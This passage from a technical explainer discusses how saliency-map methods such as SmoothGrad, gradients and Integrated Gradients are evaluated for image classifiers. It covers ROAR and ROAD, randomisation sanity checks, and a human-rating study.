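A filter whose only input is the map cannot add information about the model. Song and colleagues formalize this with the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about its source. In their example, an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and its class equals the value of the first. If a map marks the first pixel for some models and the second for others, replacing it with a map that always marks the first pixel gives a better ROAR score, although the new map contains no information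 about the model.

The theorem shows that a better ROAR score does not prove that a map is more faithful. It does not show that a blurred map is worse to use, since blurring may bring out information that was hard to see. It also does not apply to SmoothGrad itself, which queries the model again for every noisy copy and can therefore gain information.

The retrained network can also learn from the holes left by removed pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raised this concern, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analysed it. Suppose the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network learns the class from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays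 high and the good map gets a bad score. In the 2022 paper's experiments, Integrated Gradients and its two SmoothGrad variants ranked differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first.

Rong and colleagues propose a replacement test called ROAD (Remove and Debias). It fills each hole with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which makes the hole hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. With ROAD, the ranking of the three variants no longer depended on the order of removal. But blurrier maps still tended to score better. Song and colleagues found that a Gaussian filter improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

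Even without these problems, ROAR would measure how much information about the class a new network can get from the pixels, which may not be the information the original network used. If two regions of an image contain the same evidence and the original network uses only one, a correct map marks only that one. When that region is removed, the retrained network can use the other, and its accuracy does not fall.

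### Checks with randomised models

A faithful map must at least depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two ways. One check replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can fit only by memorising them. A map that barely changes in either check can't explain what the network learned.

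Gradient maps changed substantially in both checks, and Adebayo and colleagues report the same for the SmoothGrad versions of these maps when the labels were shuffled. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The signs in Integrated Gradients maps became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but the shape of a bird stayed visible in the absolute values because the method multiplies by the image. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

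These results are evidence that SmoothGrad is more than an image filter, but they are no reason to prefer it to the gradient map, which also passes. A map can pass without explaining anything. For example, a map of random numbers generated with the model's weights as the seed would change completely whenever the weights changed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the weight check favours noisy maps for this reason. The structural similarity index, a common way to compare the maps, contains the factor

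$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If two maps are identical, the factor is 1. If each then receives independent noise as strong as its signal, the factor falls to about ½, and the method seems more sensitive to the model than it is. By removing noise, SmoothGrad can therefore get a worse score than the gradient map without depending any less on the model.

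Their other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a stretch of plain water, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much of the signal past a randomised layer that the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the originals. The checks also conflict with other evidence. Guided Backpropagation fails them, but it did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients when Binder and Weber's team covered parts of the image.

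The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on this task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map may change partly because of this added noise.

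Noisier gradients also increase SmoothGrad's sampling error at a given number of samples, so part of an apparent change may come from this error. Applying the tuning procedure's correction for it would show how much.

### What people prefer

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* asked people directly which maps they found convincing. The study compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra smoothing block after its first main block of layers. The smoothing block takes the feature maps $A$, which are the grids of values that a layer passes on, and computes

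$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G(A)\big)$$

$\mathcal G$ blurs each grid with a small Gaussian filter, and the convolution mixes the blurred grids with weights learned in training.

The block blurs across neighbouring positions inside the network, while SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the whole image. Because the block is part of the network that makes the predictions, the gradient map describes the model in use. SmoothGrad leaves the predictions unchanged, so its map describes a smoothed substitute for the model in use. Adding the block avoids this mismatch, but it cannot explain an existing classifier because it changes the classifier. A third option is to classify with the average score over many noisy copies. SmoothGrad then estimates the gradient of the model in use, but every prediction takes many evaluations of the network.

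The raters were 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. They saw gradient maps for small photographs from CIFAR-10 and clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they chose the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side. The ROAD scores in the table are for gradient maps, and higher is better.

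| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| ROAD score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD score, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

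People clearly preferred the smoother maps. Most of the rise in trust came from adversarial training. The smoothing block added only 0.06 points, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.

But the raters trusted the ordinary network least, although it was the most accurate. Their distrust was partly justified, because its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 4.8% under attack, compared with about 54% for the other two. However, the raters could not see this from the maps, and the question was about the classification in front of them.

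The ratings also can't measure whether a map accurately described its model. All three maps were plain gradients, so each exactly described how its own network responds to tiny changes, yet their ratings differed by more than a point. The ROAD scores changed little in comparison. Switching from the gradient to Integrated Gradients raised the ordinary network's ROAD score on CIFAR-10 from 0.20 to 0.42, far more than either change in training did, but the raters never saw the Integrated Gradients maps.

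Researchers can separate clarity from correctness only with a task whose answer they know. They could train a classifier to rely on a small mark in the corner of the image, show people its gradient and SmoothGrad maps, and count how many find the mark with each. The closest existing evidence is an automated test by Bykov and colleagues, in which SmoothGrad maps located pasted digits better than gradient maps did. This result favours smoothing if the network relied on the digits.
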